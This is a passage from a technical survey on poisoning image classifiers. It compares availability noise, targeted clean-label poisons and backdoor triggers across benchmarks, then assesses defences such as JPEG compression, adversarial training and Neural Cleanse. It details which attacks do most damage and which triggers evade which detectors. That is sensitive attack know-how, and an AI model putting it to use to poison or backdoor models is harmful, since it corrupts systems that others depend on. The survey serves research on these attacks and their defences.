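Error-minimising noise lowers accuracy on a class much more when every training image in that class is perturbed. Zhu and colleagues added the noise only to the airplanes in CIFAR-10, which make up a tenth of the training set. Accuracy on clean airplanes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while accuracy on the other classes was 95.4%. When Yu and colleagues added such noise to a random fifth of the images instead, overall accuracy was 94.1%, because every class still had thousands of clean examples.

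## Which form does the most damage under comparable conditions?

Clean training images weaken an availability attack but help hide a backdoor, so a poisoning rate that suits one attack can make another look ineffective. The measure of success also differs, since a clean test accuracy of 10% is a good result for an availability attack but a failure for a backdoor. Published experiments also vary in the norm and size of the perturbation budget and in who controls the training, so no single number can rank the three forms.

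| Form | Goal | What the poisoner needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Availability | Access to nearly all training images, often a surrogate | Low accuracy on clean test images |
| Additive noise | Targeted | Access to about 1% of the images, a surrogate similar to the victim model | The chosen test image gets the chosen label |
| One pixel per class | Availability | Access to nearly all training images | Low accuracy on clean test images |
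| Patch or blend | Backdoor | Access to a small share of the images, usually false labels, access to the test input | Triggered images get the target label, and clean accuracy stays high |
| Generated noise | Availability | Access to nearly all training images, a trained generator | Low accuracy on clean test images |
| Generated trigger | Backdoor | A trained generator, often control of training, access to the test input | Triggered images get the target label, and clean accuracy stays high |

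Comparisons make more sense between attacks with the same goal, and several benchmarks hold at least some of the other conditions fixed.

### Availability attacks

In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested nine availability attacks with the same training procedure, using a ResNet-18 as the victim and perturbing every training image. Six of the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The L2 budget was 1.30 for the separable noise of Yu and colleagues and 1.00 for autoregressive noise, while One-Pixel Shortcut changed a single pixel. These budgets are more similar than they look, because the maximum L2 size under each is between 1 and about 1.7.

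The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the same network reached 94.3% with clean training data.

| Attack | Form | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | Additive | 6.3 |
| Autoregressive | Additive | 11.7 |
| Separable noise | Additive | 13.1 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | Local | 14.7 |
| DeepConfuse | Generated | 15.2 |
| Error-minimising, adversarially trained surrogate | Additive | 17.5 |
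| Error-minimising | Additive | 20.8 |
| Neural tangent | Additive | 22.8 |
| Error-minimising, fixed pretrained surrogate | Additive | 70.4 |

The local and generated attacks are half a point apart, and additive noise ranks both first and last. How the poisoner chose the noise mattered much more than its form. The last row also fits the ShortcutGen result, where noise computed on a well-trained, fixed network did almost no harm.

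One attack each is a thin sample of local and generated noise, and DeepConfuse dates from 2019. The benchmark has no generator that receives labels or texts. On the other datasets, Qin and colleagues tested only additive noise, and the order changed:

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 75.4 | 96.0 | 72.4 |
| Error-minimising | 20.8 | 3.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
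| Error-minimising, adversarially trained surrogate | 17.5 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Separable noise | 13.1 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Autoregressive | 11.7 | 1.9 | 19.2 | not tested |

Autoregressive noise did the most damage on both CIFAR sets and the least on house numbers. Separable noise was weak on ImageNet, possibly because its L2 limit was too small for larger images. A limit of 1.30 allows a change of about 6/255 per value on a 32×32 image but less than 1/255 on a 224×224 image, unless the researchers scaled it up.

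Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 made little difference on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 20.8% to 18.7% with error-minimising noise and rose by two points with the adversarially trained surrogate. Without a defence, these attacks had apparently done most of the damage they could at 8/255.

### Local and full-image triggers

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared two local triggers with two that cover the whole image. The local triggers were a black square in a fixed place and the same square in random places. The full-image triggers were faint sinusoidal stripes and a "low-variance" pattern, built from directions in which the training images vary little. They made the full-image triggers as opaque as they could before the change became obvious, at 0.1 for the stripes and 0.5 for the low-variance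 pattern. The squares were fully opaque. The comparison therefore roughly matches how conspicuous the triggers are, but not their norms.

The researchers took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on poisoned data. They replaced 10% of the images under the target label with stamped images from other classes, or about 2% of a dataset of flower photographs and 1% of CIFAR-10. The figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over the target classes.

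| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Stripes | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75 | 64 | 24 | 26 |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65 | 58 | 18 | 6 |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74 | 61 | 90 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74 | 53 | 63 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 43 | 79 | 16 |

The fixed square had the highest success rate on flowers with every network. On CIFAR-10, the stripes had a higher one than the square with two of the three networks. Neither local nor full-image triggers are better in general, and the choice of network could change the success rate as much as the choice of trigger. The study did not include generated triggers or clean-label attacks.

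BackdoorBench covers more kinds of trigger. Of its 20 attacks, seven use a local trigger and 13 a full-image one, and in six the trigger depends on the image. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four networks, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They score each pair by

(max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

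A defence that removes a fully successful backdoor without otherwise harming the model scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Most defences scored high against the BadNets patch but low on all four datasets against Chen and colleagues' blended-image attack, which is almost as old. A full-image pattern may therefore do more lasting damage than a patch, even if both work equally well at first.

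BackdoorBench leaves out availability attacks and targeted poisoning without a trigger. It also mixes attacks that only require supplying data with attacks that require control of the training, such as LIRA and Input-Aware. A higher success rate for LIRA than for BadNets would therefore partly reflect the attacker's control of the training.

### Clean-label attacks with one budget

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested six clean-label attacks under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Four of them target a single test image: feature collision, gradient matching, Convex Polytope (which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space) and its successor, Bullseye Polytope. The other two are the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues, both with a 5×5 patch.

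In the transfer tests, the victim trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 were poisons. The lower layers came from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the attacker had either that network or a different one. In the other tests, the victim trained a network from scratch, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 or 250 in Tiny ImageNet. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Transfer, same network | Transfer, other networks | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
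|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |
| Turner and colleagues | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Saha and colleagues | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope was by far the most effective attack when the attacker knew the network, but it was nearly useless against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where gradient matching did best. The order in the last column is uncertain because each attack was tried only 25 times, which gives a standard error of about ten percentage points.

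The two backdoors did badly partly because of the rules. The limit of 8/255 also applies to the patch in the training images, which rules out a clearly visible patch. In a setting close to its original one, with noise of up to 16/255, the attack of Turner and colleagues succeeded 86% of the time. This fell to 10% when Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the limit, and to 1% when they kept the limit at 16/255 but added random crops and flips. The picture on the patch also mattered, and the success rate was 2% with the patch that Saha and colleagues had used.

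Feature collision was just as fragile. It succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 4% of the time when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of a small, older network. Flipping the target image horizontally lowered the rate to 7%, which matters if the target is a real object that the attacker cannot photograph from every angle in advance.

The benchmark can rank ways of choosing small additive noise. It doesn't include false-label patches or generated noise, so it doesn't show whether an attacker would do better with a visible patch.

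### The poisoning rate

Dataset size can greatly affect an attack's success even when the poisoning rate stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, using each attack's original setting. The figures are again success rates in percent.

| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | 100 | 88 | 26 |
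| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 78 |
| Saha and colleagues | 26 | 50 | 53 |
| Turner and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 92 |

The attacks that ranked best and worst on the smallest set switched ranks on the largest. One plausible reason is that Convex Polytope has to outweigh the clean images near a single target, which are more numerous in a larger set, while a backdoor requires the network to learn a new pattern, which takes a minimum number of examples.

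Triggers also differ in how many poisoned images they need. *BaDExpert* (2023) poisoned 0.3% of the training images for a patch, a blended cartoon and a generated trigger. It used 2% for sinusoidal stripes and for ISSBA, the hidden-text trigger, because these attacks did not succeed often enough at lower rates. For WaNet it used the recommended 5%, plus another 10% that were warped but correctly labelled. Truong and colleagues, by contrast, found stripes very effective on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the target class replaced, but they used false labels, whereas the usual stripe attack is clean-label.

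The success rate also depends on which classes the poisoned images come from. Using stripes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, Truong and colleagues reached 97% when they took the images from all the other classes, but 58% when they took the same number from one class. When the trigger appears on many kinds of object, the network is more likely to link it to the label regardless of the object.

A higher poisoning rate usually makes a backdoor more effective, but Wu and colleagues found that when the victim retrained the model on a small clean set, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. To explain the drop, they examined a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly before retraining, so retraining changed little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed the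 weights enough to weaken the backdoor.

Availability attacks are far more sensitive to clean images in the training set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) tested class-targeted error-maximising noise of up to 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 8.2% when every image had the noise, but 87.2% when a fifth of the images were clean. Few owners control even 80% of the images a company collects. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

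### A challenge to the limit

Yu and Sakuma nevertheless argue that partial poisoning can work. They attribute earlier failures to the usual two-level optimization problem. Once the victim's data include clean images, training lowers the loss on clean images while the poisoner tries to raise it, so the two levels have conflicting objectives.

Their parameter matching attack aims at a set of weights instead of a high loss. It trains a "destination" model on the same images, but with random false labels on the poisoner's share. The noise should make a surrogate trained on the correct labels end up with similar weights. At each training step, the method minimises

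‖θ'_des − θ'(δ)‖² / ‖θ'_des − θ_des‖²

Here θ_des and θ'_des are the destination model's weights before and after the step, and θ'(δ) are the surrogate's weights after it. The denominator keeps the measure from shrinking as the steps get smaller late in training. As in gradient matching, correctly labeled images imitate the effect of mislabeled ones, but here the aim is to damage the model as a whole.

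The poisoner does not know the victim's clean images and uses other images from the same source. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the budget. A network trained only on clean data scored 94.2%.

| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

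Yu and Sakuma also gave seven older attacks the largest budget, except for one whose perturbation size they could not set directly. With 80% of the data poisoned, these attacks left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8%. DeepConfuse did the most damage, slightly more than class-targeted error-maximising noise. With every image poisoned, the error-maximising noise again did more damage than DeepConfuse, while parameter matching left 19.4% accuracy.

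The new attack does more than make images useless for training. In a version where the poisoner knew the clean images, a network trained on data that was four-fifths poisoned scored 57.8%. Huang and colleagues had reached 84.3% by training on only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, so a victim would probably do better to discard the poisoned images.

But the result required noise three times as strong as the usual limit, and at 8/255 the attack barely worked. Training a separate model on each data source also identified the poisoned one every time. The Bayes-error noise of Zhang and colleagues is another partial exception, with 69.7% accuracy on half-clean data, but the old limit still holds for most small noise.

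The same experiments show that comparing numbers from different papers is risky. On 100 ImageNet classes with every image perturbed, Yu and Sakuma measured 26.7% accuracy with error-minimising noise of 25/255, while Qin and colleagues measured 2.9% with noise a third as strong. The difference must come from the data selection or the training procedure.

### Other architectures

Availability noise transfers well between networks trained from scratch. Qin and colleagues computed error-minimising noise on a ResNet-18. Four other convolutional networks trained on data with this noise scored between 13.6% and 15.6%, below the ResNet-18's 20.8%. With autoregressive noise, the same four networks scored between 11.8% and 13.7%.

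Targeted poisoning depends much more on the surrogate than shortcuts do. Gradient matching with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 45% of the time on a new ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG-11. In the transfer tests, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the surrogate differed from the victim's network. A targeted attack has to move one decision boundary past one particular image. Shortcuts transfer better because they only have to be easy to learn, and the same patterns are easy for many networks.

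### Contrastive learning

A company that cannot train a useful classifier on protected images might try contrastive learning instead. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested this in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* with SimCLR, a contrastive method that reached 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They trained both the network and its final classification layer on perturbed images.

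| Noise | Form | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separable noise | Additive | 90.6 |
| Error-minimising | Additive | 89.0 |
| Autoregressive | Additive | 88.8 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | Local | 86.7 |
| DeepConfuse | Generated | 86.1 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | Additive | 48.4 |
| Error-maximising, ordinary | Additive | 41.5 |

Again, the goal used to choose the noise mattered more than the form. Most shortcuts did little harm, whether additive, local or generated, but error-maximising noise still worked. To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured how closely two random crops of the same image agree in feature space,

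E‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(x))‖²

where π and τ are random augmentations and g gives the features, scaled to length 1. They compared the value for clean and poisoned images, and did the same for a measure of how evenly the features spread out. The larger the two differences, the lower the accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. If clean and poisoned features are similar, a final layer that has learned from poisoned images also works on clean ones.

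The researchers then strengthened both basic methods by computing the noise with augmentations typical of contrastive learning, such as strong crops, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. This lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 89.0% to 52.4% with error-minimising noise and from 48.4% to 39.1% with class-targeted noise.

A determined victim can try several training methods and keep the best model, so Wang and colleagues compared attacks by the highest accuracy across ordinary training and four contrastive methods. Their ordinary error-maximising noise did the most damage on CIFAR-10, holding that accuracy to 35.5%. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) pursues the same goal. Its noise was slightly more damaging against SimCLR, which reached 31.4%, but another contrastive method reached 61.8%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the augmented error-minimising noise held accuracy to 7.5%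 or less under every training method, while one method reached 24.8% against the augmented class-targeted noise. The ranking of the two basic methods therefore depends on the dataset here too.

### Pretrained networks

The earlier tests by Wang, Ni and colleagues froze the first layers of a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, let the victim retrain every layer, and unlearnable examples still lost much of their effect. The noise gradually became effective again as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. When a network started from random weights, training on error-minimising noise changed those weights little. The weights of a pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose along with its training accuracy.

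Their response, BAIT, uses noise to override what the network already recognises. Let xᵢ be an image of class i and δᵢ the noise for that class. BAIT solves

min over δ of E[L(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), j)], with j ≠ i

θ = argmin over θ of E[L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), i)]

The first line requires that the noise for cats makes the network label a dog as a cat. Noise that only accompanies cat features would fail this test, because the dog has no cat features. The second line is the victim's training on images with the matching noise. Before each update, BAIT trains a copy of the surrogate for several steps to measure how the noise affects later training. It first targets the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, then random wrong classes, and finally the least likely ones.

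BAIT is generated noise because an encoder–decoder computes the noise from the image, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of pretrained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. It includes two older generators, from *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* and *One for All*.

| Noise | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
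| Error-minimising | 61.8 | 57.5 | 80.9 | 63.3 |
| Separable noise | 54.2 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| Game-theoretic generator | 23.2 | 71.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| One for All | 65.7 | 72.8 | 50.8 | 74.9 |
| BAIT | 14.4 | 14.8 | 22.1 | 20.3 |

The older generators have no consistent advantage over additive noise, so BAIT's success probably comes from its objective. BAIT was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the four networks still scored between 20.8% and 28.0%, compared with 55.7% to 63.6% on clean data.

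The pretrained victim models were also rather weak. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch usually reaches about 94% on clean CIFAR-10, ten points more than the pretrained ResNet-18 reached here. Better-tuned training might recover more of the accuracy lost to the noise. The comparison also leaves out one-pixel attacks and error-maximising noise.

### The cost of making the perturbation

Noise that takes longer to make does not always do more damage. In tests by Qin and colleagues, separable noise did about two points more damage than DeepConfuse, although separable noise takes less than three seconds to make and DeepConfuse took ten days to train. A ready-made patch requires almost no computation.

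The extra computation can make an attack more effective against victims that are harder to poison. On one graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 2.2 hours to make their augmented error-maximising noise for CIFAR-10 and 2.7 hours for the error-minimising kind. Three earlier attacks that train on a contrastive loss took 8.5, 16 and 48 hours, because contrastive training needs large batches and around 1,000 passes through the data. The fastest attack took 0.16 seconds per image and the slowest took 3.5 seconds. The slowest also had almost no effect on ordinary training, where the victim reached 94.5% accuracy.

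### The strongest choice for each goal

Direct comparisons suggest that class-targeted error-maximising noise lowers the accuracy of a network trained from scratch the most, provided that the poisoner can perturb every image. One-pixel and generated noise were about equally strong in the same test. Newer generators that receive labels might rank higher than DeepConfuse, but this is an inference from separate papers. Against pretrained networks, BAIT beat every other method in its own comparison, but nobody has run the same test on all three forms.

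Direct comparisons of attacks that change a single prediction cover only additive noise. Among these attacks, Bullseye Polytope works best if the attacker knows the victim's pretrained network, while gradient matching was clearly better when the network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

In backdoor attacks, squares worked better on one dataset and stripes on another, so the direct evidence doesn't favor either local or full-image triggers in general. Marksman's generated triggers beat patches in a direct comparison where the attacker wanted to choose among many target classes. Comparisons between papers provide most of the support for two other claims, that a visible patch with false labels needs the fewest poisoned images and that generated triggers achieve the same success with much fainter changes. Attackers who used the faintest triggers usually also ran the training, which may explain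 part of that success.

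## Which defences work against which form?

Most victims in these comparisons trained on the poisoned data without precautions. A victim can instead alter the images before training, change the training itself, or search the finished model for a backdoor. Each defence assumes something about the perturbation, for example that it consists of fine detail or that it is a small fixed pattern, and tends to fail when the assumption is wrong. Most defences also lower accuracy on clean data. Victims with plenty of clean images may not need a defence against availability attacks, since clean data dilute most of them.

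### Colour noise and fine noise

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) examined the noise from 12 availability attacks and found two main kinds. Noise computed on a barely trained surrogate, such as error-minimising noise, changes slowly across the image but differs a lot between the red, green and blue channels. Noise computed on a fully trained surrogate, such as class-targeted error-maximising noise, changes from pixel to pixel. Networks tend to fit slowly changing patterns early in training and fine ones later, which would explain the difference. The researchers found that the later in a surrogate's training they computed the noise, the finer it was, whether it lowered or raised the loss.

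Two ordinary image operations can remove these kinds of noise. Greyscale conversion replaces the three channels with a weighted sum, usually 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Suppose the noise raises red by 8 brightness levels and lowers green by 4. The grey value changes by

0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04

so almost nothing is left of the noise. If the noise raises all three channels by 8, however, the grey value also rises by 8.

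JPEG compression removes fine detail. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains that JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at a lower resolution, and rewrites each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns. JPEG then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for finer waves.

When noise of 8 brightness levels alternates like a chessboard across a mid-grey block, its strongest wave has a strength of about 53. At JPEG quality 10 out of 100, the usual rounding step for that wave is 255, so the strength rounds to zero and the noise vanishes. If the noise instead brightens the whole block by 8 levels, the strength is 64 and the step is 80, so the strength rounds up to 80 and the block ends up 10 levels brighter.

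The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in percent. The JPEG quality was 10.

| Noise | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Error-minimising | 21.1 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| DeepConfuse | 16.3 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| ShortcutGen | 33.1 | 86.4 | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| Neural tangent | 42.5 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
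| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 8.2 | 9.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Autoregressive | 13.3 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 83.2 |
| Separable noise | 19.1 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 36.6 | 42.4 | 82.5 | 14.4 |

Greyscale conversion almost completely undoes both error-minimising noise, which is optimised image by image, and DeepConfuse, which uses a generator. It does nothing against class-targeted error-maximising noise. Its success depends more on how slowly the noise varies across the image and how much it differs between colours than on how the poisoner produced it.

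JPEG compression helps against every kind of noise in the table, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by nine points, which limits how much accuracy it can restore. A victim who doesn't know which noise the images contain can apply both operations. With both, accuracy was between 79% and 83% for 11 of the 12 attacks, and 70% for neural tangent noise.

Liu, Zhao and Larson also compressed test images to check that compression removes what the network relies on. A network trained on error-minimising noise classified 99.9% of test images correctly when they carried the same kind of noise, but only 11.9% after those images were compressed.

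### Larger photographs and stronger noise

Compression was less successful on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a network trained on clean images scored 62.0%. With error-minimising noise, JPEG raised accuracy from 31.5% to 49.9%, and greyscale conversion did equally well. With separable noise, the better of the two operations raised it only from 26.3% to 31.4%. The size of the photographs may be part of the reason, because JPEG blocks are always 8 pixels wide. The same noise pattern stretched over a larger photograph changes more slowly within each block, so more of it remains after rounding.

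Stronger noise is also harder to remove. When Liu, Zhao and Larson doubled the budget for error-minimising noise to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.9% with greyscale conversion and 63.4% with JPEG. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found a similar pattern in test-time attacks on trained models, where JPEG often undid small adversarial perturbations but failed against larger ones.

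### Filtering and redrawing the picture

A low-pass filter removes fine detail more directly than JPEG does, by keeping only the gradual changes across an image. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) uses one because JPEG involves so many steps that it is hard to tell which of them removes the noise.

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a low-pass filter to CIFAR-10 images before training. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 54.2% with separable noise, but only from 16.4% to 23.6% with error-minimising noise. They conclude that the older kinds of noise depend mostly on fine detail. Liu, Zhao and Larson's distinction fits error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 better, because slow colour changes pass through a low-pass filter.

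Some other ways of cleaning images affect slow patterns more than fine detail, so slow noise is not safe from all purification. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) compared resizing with GridPure, a more elaborate purification method, and found that resizing mainly changed fine detail, while GridPure changed slow patterns considerably.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses an encoder to reduce a picture to a short, slightly random code and a decoder to rebuild the whole picture from that code. The code holds little information, so the rebuilt picture should keep the main content and lose faint noise. The figures below are from the comparison by Cai and colleagues, which includes D-VAE, a purification method of this kind.

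| Noise | Accuracy after D-VAE (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.3 |
| Error-minimising | 91.4 |
| Separable noise | 91.2 |
| Autoregressive | 91.8 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 89.0 |

D-VAE restored more accuracy than JPEG against all four kinds of noise and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. It also worked on autoregressive noise, against which orthogonal projection had been largely ineffective in one test. However, the victim must train the VAE first, whereas JPEG compression is built into most image software.

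### Adversarial training and the single pixel

Adversarial training doesn't depend on how fine the noise is, only on how large it is. With rᵢ for the noise that the victim adds to the perturbed image xᵢ + δᵢ, the problem is

min over θ of Σ max over rᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ + rᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖rᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

If no entry of δᵢ exceeds ε, then rᵢ = −δᵢ is an allowed change and restores the clean image. A network that relies only on the noise would do badly on that image, so training pushes it towards features that a change of this size can't erase.

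These features are harder to learn, and some useful features of clean images are also faint enough to erase. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 85.0%. It also took about seven times as long as training on compressed images, because the victim has to search for new noise at every step.

The argument fails when a perturbation changes a few pixels by a lot. Suppose One-Pixel Shortcut turns a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the victim can darken the pixel by at most 8 levels, which leaves it 247 levels brighter than it was originally. Raising the limit to 255/255 would cover the change, but it would also allow the victim's noise to replace the whole picture.

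This explains the 14.4% in the table, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues reported about adversarial training. A median filter works much better and takes little compute. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so an isolated black or white pixel disappears. In tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson, this raised accuracy with One-Pixel Shortcut to 85.2%. Accuracy with error-minimising noise was only 21.7%, because neighbouring pixels carry similar noise and the filter leaves it almost unchanged.

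A victim can also transform the training images in ways that are not limited to small pixel changes, but ordinary augmentations of this kind are often too weak. Against error-minimising noise, Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy only to 32.8%, and two methods that blank out or swap parts of images raised it less. *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023) therefore proposes adversarial augmentations, which apply the idea of adversarial training to image transformations instead of small pixel noise.

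### Poisons that depend on precision

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, exploit a weakness of targeted poisoning. In gradient matching, a poisoned image's training gradient must point in a particular direction. Only some perturbations within the budget achieve this, so a little extra noise should spoil the match.

The victim doesn't know which images are poisoned and has to add noise to all of them without hiding their content. For each image x, the method looks for "friendly" noise e by minimising

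KL(f(x + e), f(x)) − λ‖e‖₂, with ‖e‖∞ ≤ 16/255

KL measures how much the noise changes the network's predictions, and the second term rewards large noise. The noise is therefore strong where it has little effect on the predictions and weak elsewhere. The victim computes e once, after five passes through the data. From then on, each image also gets new random noise on every pass.

The main test used gradient matching with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 16/255. The table gives the attack's success rate over 20 trials.

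| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 93.5 | not reported |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 75 | 93.7 | 2 h 55 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60 | 92.0 | 2 h 37 min |
| Adversarial training adapted to poisons | 0 | 91.3 | 4 h 30 min |
| Friendly noise with two-valued random noise | 0 | 91.5 | 37 min |

Twenty failed attempts don't prove that the attack never works. If its true success rate were 10%, there would still be about a one in eight chance of all 20 attempts failing. The friendly noise may also matter less than its name suggests, because uniform random noise of up to 32/255 alone also reduced the success rate to 0%, with clean accuracy at 91.6%. Other types of random noise, used alone, lowered clean accuracy by about two points more.

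Against Sleeper Agent, the clean-label backdoor that uses gradient matching, the defence lowered the success rate from 83.5% to 21.5% and clean accuracy from 91.6% to 89.8%. The defence was less effective when the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Feature collision still succeeded 30% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 35%, down from 100% for both without it, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. The lower layers can't adapt to the added noise, which may explain the larger drop in accuracy.

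### Reconstructing a fixed patch

A victim who receives a finished model may have no poisoned images to clean. Neural Cleanse, the search for unusually small patches described earlier, needs only the model and some clean images x. For each class c, it looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), c) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small if the pattern makes the model assign the images to class c, and the second penalises large masks. The method then compares mask sizes. Suppose the masks for nine classes have between 90 and 110 pixels, while the mask for "airplane" has only 12. If the median is 99 and the typical deviation from it, scaled in the usual way, is about 10, then "airplane" scores (99 − 12)/10, or about 9, far above the threshold of 2.

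The comparison relies on the trigger being small, the same in every image and tied to one class. In an all-to-all attack, every class may have a small trigger, so none stands out. If the trigger works only on images from one source class, a search over images of all classes may not find it. *DeBackdoor* reports that, in tests with patches on CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse had a detection rate of 90% when the trigger worked on images from every class, but 7% when it worked on images from only one.

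That may also be why Neural Cleanse failed against Sleeper Agent, whose trigger is meant for images from a chosen source class. In the comparison by Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, the defence made no measurable difference, and the attack still succeeded 85.1% of the time.

### Reconstructing filters and warps

A colour filter changes every pixel, and a warp changes different pixels in each picture, so a small fixed mask describes neither. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for the trigger in a transformed version of the picture:

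x̃ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t)

P is a network that transforms the picture, and Q transforms it back. If P and Q leave the picture unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary patch. But a suitable P can turn a filter that affects the whole picture into a change to a small part of P(x). The trigger is still a fixed mask and pattern, but its effect on the pixels can vary from image to image.

A search this flexible could easily find a transformation that fools even a clean model. UNICORN therefore requires that Q(P(x)) stay close to x, that the mask cover at most a tenth of the transformed picture, and that the triggered picture still look like the original.

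In a backdoored network, the internal activations that respond to the trigger should lead to the target class whatever else the picture contains. UNICORN makes this a further condition, which it tests by combining the trigger's activations with those from other pictures. On one network, the reconstructed triggers worked 94.3% of the time with this condition and 64.6% without it.

The table compares UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models. "Trigger success" is how often the reconstructed trigger works on new images. Detection figures are out of 20 backdoored models. Each method also flagged one of 20 clean models in each group.

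| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, trigger success (%) | UNICORN, trigger success (%) | Neural Cleanse, detected | UNICORN, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, blend or stripes | 90.9 | 99.5 | 19 | 19 |
| Colour filters | 68.3 | 96.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.9 | 99.95 | 8 | 18 |

UNICORN greatly improves detection of the other patterns but does not improve detection of the simple ones. It needs about ten clean images per class, and it needs full access to the model because its search follows gradients through the network.

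### A fixed trigger left behind by a varying one

*DeBackdoor* works without that access and needs only the model's output probabilities for the inputs it is run on. It starts with a random trigger of a given type, such as a patch, a blend or a warp, and changes it slightly at each step. It keeps changes that improve the trigger and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The attack success rate is an awkward guide for this search, since it stays the same until at least one image changes class. The method therefore uses a smooth version,

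s = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·d(x)))

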